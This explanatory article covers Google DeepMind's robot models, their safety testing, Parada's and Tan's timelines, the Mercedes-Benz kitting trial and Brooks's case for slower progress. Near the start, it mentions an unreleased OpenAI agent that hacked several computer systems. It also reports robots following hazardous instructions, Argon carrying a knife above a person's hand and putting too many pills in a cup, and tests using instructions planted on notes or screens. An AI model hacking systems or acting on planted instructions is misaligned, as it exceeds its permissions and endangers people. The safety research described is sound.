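Will Knight, who interviewed Parada for WIRED in July 2026, wrote that earlier research had found unexpected and sometimes dangerous behaviour when leading AI models control robots. He also mentioned an unreleased OpenAI agent that had hacked several computer systems. Parada accepted the concern, telling him that the safety question is "even more pressing because you're putting them in a lot ..." and that she expected "a lot of uncertainty that will show up." She again described a layered approach, with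 guardrails on each model. She did not respond to any particular study in the remarks WIRED printed.

One such study is *LLM-driven robots risk enacting discrimination, violence, and unlawful actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2025). Zhu and colleagues cite it as evidence that robots running on these models may follow hazardous instructions, though they consider the scenarios in this and similar work limited. Discrimination is a useful addition to the list of harms because a robot could serve some people worse than others without touching anyone, and collision sensors would not detect it.

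In September 2026 the testing group Robocurve gave three AI models control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly asked them to carry out five dangerous tasks. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each model faced each task 20 times, so that model refused that task every time and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals. None of the three was a Gemini model, so the result is a warning about the general approach but little evidence about Parada's robots in particular.

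Zhu and colleagues' work is more relevant because they tested Argon. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a physical arm. Some are plainly harmful requests, but many are ordinary jobs that involve a hazard, such as moving a cup past a laptop. The team counts potential harm as harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Argon caused harm in 9.06% of 276 simulated runs, the lowest rate of the four general models tested in simulation. On the physical arm, it did so in two of 13 runs, which are too few to say much about the true rate.

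Argon sometimes acted unsafely despite its 99.5%. It never followed the instructions that the researchers planted in the scene, for example on a note or a tablet screen. But when a hand entered the basket where it was about to put a knife, it kept moving the knife above the hand. In a simulated run, it put several pills into a cup although the user could take only one. Resistance to jailbreaks is useful, but testing for it doesn't measure this kind of mistake, since nobody was trying to trick Argon in either case.

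The same study offers some support for Parada's layers. Zhu and colleagues added a separate model that checks the task, each proposed action, and moments such as opening the gripper, and they gave the planner and the checker the same written safety rules. This design is close to the "safety brain" that Sermanet and colleagues sketched in 2025. Argon's harm rate fell to 5.80% in simulation and to zero in the 13 physical runs. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate in simulation fell from 11.23% to zero, and in the team's timing tests the checks lengthened runs by under 2%.

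Working safely near people remains difficult. On the physical arm, Argon and three other leading models never managed to move a cleaver safely around a hand or pass someone a small knife. In many of the trials, the robot did not attempt the task.

*Tripwire* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in 168 scenes with a person in the robot's way. A robot policy called XR, working alone, touched the person in 86 of them. Adding an AI agent to supervise it reduced that to 66, and letting the agent program its own conditions for breaking off a movement, called interrupts, reduced it to 32. But with interrupts, the robot avoided touching the person without finishing the job in 71 of the 168 runs.

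## How soon does she expect useful robots, and what evidence is there?

A useful robot could mean one that works in a factory, where the owner controls the parts, the layout and who walks past; one that works in a home, where almost nothing is controlled; or one that can do anything a human can, which is what Parada means by physical AGI. These milestones may be many years apart, so a forecast for one is not much help in predicting the others. Parada has made only a few short remarks on timing, which appear below with one from her colleague Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind.

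| Date | Speaker | Subject | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | Parada, to Meares | Robots in homes | "some years away" |
| Autumn 2025 | Parada, quoted by RoboHorizon | Her team's long-term hopes | Once "after my career"; now perhaps five or 10 years |
| Autumn 2025 | Parada, quoted by RoboHorizon | Robots in homes | "one of the last frontiers" |
| 7 July 2026 | Parada, abstract of her Paris keynote | General-purpose robots | "We're just getting started" |
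| July 2026 | Parada, to WIRED | Physical AGI | "another milestone" on the path |
| 2026 | Tan, quoted by Rachman and colleagues | Robots in daily life | "between 5 to 10 years" |

Parada does not give a year in any of these remarks. The producers' description of Fry's podcast episode with her, from May 2025, does not include a forecast either.

The second remark in the table comes closest to a forecast. Parada told The Humanoid Hub that everyone on the team used to think "this will happen after my career", but that they were now discussing how far off it was: "Five years? Are we talking 10 years?" Counted from autumn 2025, that would mean 2030 or 2035. But she gave both numbers as questions, and it isn't clear what "this" was. RoboHorizon introduces the quotation by describing the dream of a robot that learns by watching a person. Such a robot would fall well short of physical AGI, and it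 might still be too slow or expensive for anyone to buy. The remark is good evidence that her team had become more optimistic, but it does little to support any particular date.

She has said nearly as little about factories, though her remarks imply that they come before homes. She told Meares that general models could help with complicated, precise industrial work in places that don't suit people. In Rogers's *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* (2026), an article for Scientific American, she explains that today's robots sometimes need their surroundings to be exact to the centimetre or millimetre, because "all they're doing is repeating motions." A robot that could pick up a part lying at an odd angle would save a factory some of the work of arranging things so exactly, even if it couldn't cook or make a bed.

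### Jie Tan's forecast

Tan said that three years earlier he would have answered "probably not in my lifetime", and two years earlier "maybe 10 years." He now says five to 10. A blog post, *The engineer said ‘beyond my lifetime.’ Now he says five years*, attributes the same three answers to an unnamed engineer, dates them to the week Gemini Robotics 2 came out, and calls the sharp drop in the estimate more revealing than the technology.

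The drop in Tan's estimate looks smaller in calendar years. If he was speaking in July 2026, his answer from two years earlier implied a date of about 2034, which is within the 2031 to 2036 range implied by his current answer. Almost all of the change happened between 2023 and 2024, before the first Gemini Robotics model existed. His expected date has hardly moved since then, even though his team has released several generations of models, which could mean that progress has been about as fast as he expected.

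"Daily life" is also vague. It might include delivery robots on the pavement or robots in hospital corridors, while Parada puts homes among the last places robots will reach. Her team's "five or 10 years" and Tan's "5 to 10" come from people in the same group who have probably discussed the question with each other, so the two forecasts may not be independent. Their access to unpublished results is a reason to take them seriously, but they work for a company that benefits from optimism.

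### What the company has committed to

Google DeepMind doesn't make the humanoids that its models control, so it depends on partners for the robots and for places to use them. Apptronik, a partner since the models first appeared in March 2025, supplies the Apollo humanoid and helped bring the robots to a customer in the Mercedes-Benz trial. Boston Dynamics became a partner in January 2026, and WIRED describes Google DeepMind as providing the brains for that company's legged robots.

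Both partnerships suggest that Google expects the first uses to be in industry. They are poor evidence of when, since a research partnership can run for years without producing anything a customer would pay for. 凤凰网 reports that the newest model, version 2.5, is open only to Google's robotics partners and that the company has not said whether or when the public will get it.

Shipments may be a better guide to what buyers expect. Rachman and colleagues put them at about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and project about 82,000 in 2026. Even the projected figure is under 2% of the roughly five million industrial robots already in use, and shipment counts don't distinguish humanoids bought for research or display from those that do a job.

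### The Mercedes-Benz trial

The best evidence on the factory milestone is the trial at the two Mercedes-Benz plants, where Apollo 2 robots sorted loose metal brackets into containers for the production line, a job called kitting. 凤凰网 reports that the robots worked autonomously on active lines and that the company reported a 96% success rate.

Kitting is a sensible first job because the brackets are rigid and hard to break, the same few types recur, and the robot works at a fixed station. People do it now because the parts lie in a heap, which a machine that only repeats motions can't handle.

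The result also compares well with the group's own work in July 2026, when a pair of Franka arms with simple grippers succeeded 78.9% of the time at "diverse tool kitting", according to Humanoid Guide. That is a failure rate of about 21%, compared with 4% less than four months later, on a more complicated robot and outside the laboratory. The July task was probably harder, though, because a varied set of tools is more difficult to handle than a bin of brackets.

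In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, attributes part of the improvement to a few weeks of post-training (further training on top of the finished model). He said it had raised performance markedly, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real line. That is encouraging because robots often do much worse outside the place where they were trained. But the post-training took weeks, whereas Parada gives a "few hours" for adapting the On-Device model to a new two-armed robot. Getting a robot to attempt a task is evidently much quicker than getting it to succeed 96% of the time, and a factory with 50 different jobs would care mostly about how long it takes to reach that success rate.

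凤凰网 notes that the company has not disclosed how long the trial task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was running. The news reports also don't include how often a person stepped in. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as still in its proof-of-concept phase, so the trial shows that the robot can do the job but not that using it would save Mercedes-Benz money.

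The more attempts the robots make, the more precisely their success rate can be estimated. If they succeeded 24 times out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be from about 80% to almost 100%. If they succeeded 480 times out of 500, the plausible range would be about 94% to 97.5%.

### What 96% means on a production line

*谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, quotes an online commenter who said that on an assembly line, the 4% of attempts that fail are what count. At a 96% success rate, 1,000 attempts would produce about 40 failures. If attempts are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%.

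If the line needs one bracket a minute, the robot would fail about once every 25 minutes, or 19 times in an eight-hour shift. To have a 95% chance of getting through 20 brackets without a failure, it would need to succeed about 99.7% of the time, which means cutting its failure rate to roughly a fifteenth.

This assumes that an "attempt" is one bracket. If an attempt is a container of ten, and one bad bracket makes the whole container count as a failure, then the robot already handles single brackets correctly about 99.6% of the time, which is close to the target. The company could resolve this by publishing its definition of an attempt.

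A failure matters more if the robot doesn't detect it. If the ER model detects a dropped bracket, the result is a short delay. If it detected every failure and the second try also worked 96% of the time, only 1.6 attempts in 1,000 would still fail, and the chance of 20 successes in a row would rise to about 97%. (The published 96% may already include such retries, which would rule out this improvement.) An undetected bracket in the wrong slot is much worse, because it goes on to the line and a worker may fit it to a car. A factory manager would therefore benefit more from knowing how much of the 4% the robot detected than from a slightly higher success rate.

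A home also lacks most of what makes the factory job manageable. There is no technician nearby, the objects change every day, and few people would put up with resetting a robot 19 times in a day.

### The case for slower progress

Rodney Brooks, co-founder of Roomba maker iRobot and former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, argued in detail that progress will be slower in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He mainly disputes the idea that humanoids will learn to use their hands from videos of people at work.

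Brooks accepts that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language models. But he argues that in each case engineers had already worked out how to capture the right kind of data and prepare it for the machine, and that nobody has done this for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video records nothing from them. He describes an experiment in which a person lights a match easily, then struggles once her fingertips are numb, even though her eyes and muscles work as well as before.

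The results for version 2.5 answer part of this. 智东西 gives success rates for several tasks that involve a lot of contact:

- closing the lid of a black toolbox rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%;
- taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%;
- sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush rose from 0% to 52%.

The VLA, as Parada describes it, works from camera images and an instruction. If touch were essential for all contact-heavy work, such a model should not get from 0% to 93% on a toolbox lid. Brooks could fairly reply that closing a lid takes little precision, since a robot can push it roughly in the right direction until it shuts. Sweeping requires steady pressure from the brush against the floor, and the robot still fails at it about half the time. In July, five-fingered hands failed more than half the time on four of five tasks. Brooks's claim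 about human-level dexterity stands, although his title now looks too strong for simpler kinds of handling.

News reports differ on the overall figures. Dotson says version 2.5 had success rates of 30% to 100%, whereas 凤凰网, Gasgoo and 智东西 say it improved on the earlier model by 30% to 100%. The second reading is more likely, and 智东西 specifies that the gains are relative and vary by type of task. For example, a type of task that used to succeed 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time. On this reading, the lowest success rate is unknown, but it can be no higher than the 52% for sweeping.

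A second argument for slower progress is that robots have far less data to learn from than large language models do. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train one of these models. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Goldberg suggests that people expect humanoids soon partly because they trust successful executives who promise them and partly because science fiction has made such robots feel familiar. This explains why the belief is popular but doesn't show that it is false, so the data gap is the stronger argument.

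Google DeepMind's answer is to make more data, partly with simulations that Argon builds from real scenes. Gasgoo reports that Argon also analyses why tasks failed. Simulation should help most with movement and rigid objects, which are easier to simulate, and least with Brooks's concerns, which are cloth, liquids and the feel of a slipping grip. Rao concedes to Rogers that handling things is harder than acrobatics. He says a backflip requires a robot to understand its own body, but cooking eggs requires it "to understand the world."

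Brooks's other objection is that large walking robots are dangerous to stand near. A robot twice as tall as another with the same proportions has eight times the mass, so it needs far more energy to stay upright and does far more damage if it falls. He advises people to keep three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. The Mercedes-Benz trial is little evidence against this, because the published accounts describe version 2.5 controlling the arms and hands, and give no figures for walking or for falls near workers. Better judgement from the ER model also wouldn't change how mass and energy increase with height.

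He expects plenty of robots called humanoids within 15 years, but thinks many will have wheels instead of legs and grippers instead of fingers. That would be bad for companies that depend entirely on the human shape, but would matter much less to Parada, who told The Humanoid Hub that she expects "a very rich ecosystem of many different robot types", and whose models already run arms with two-fingered grippers.
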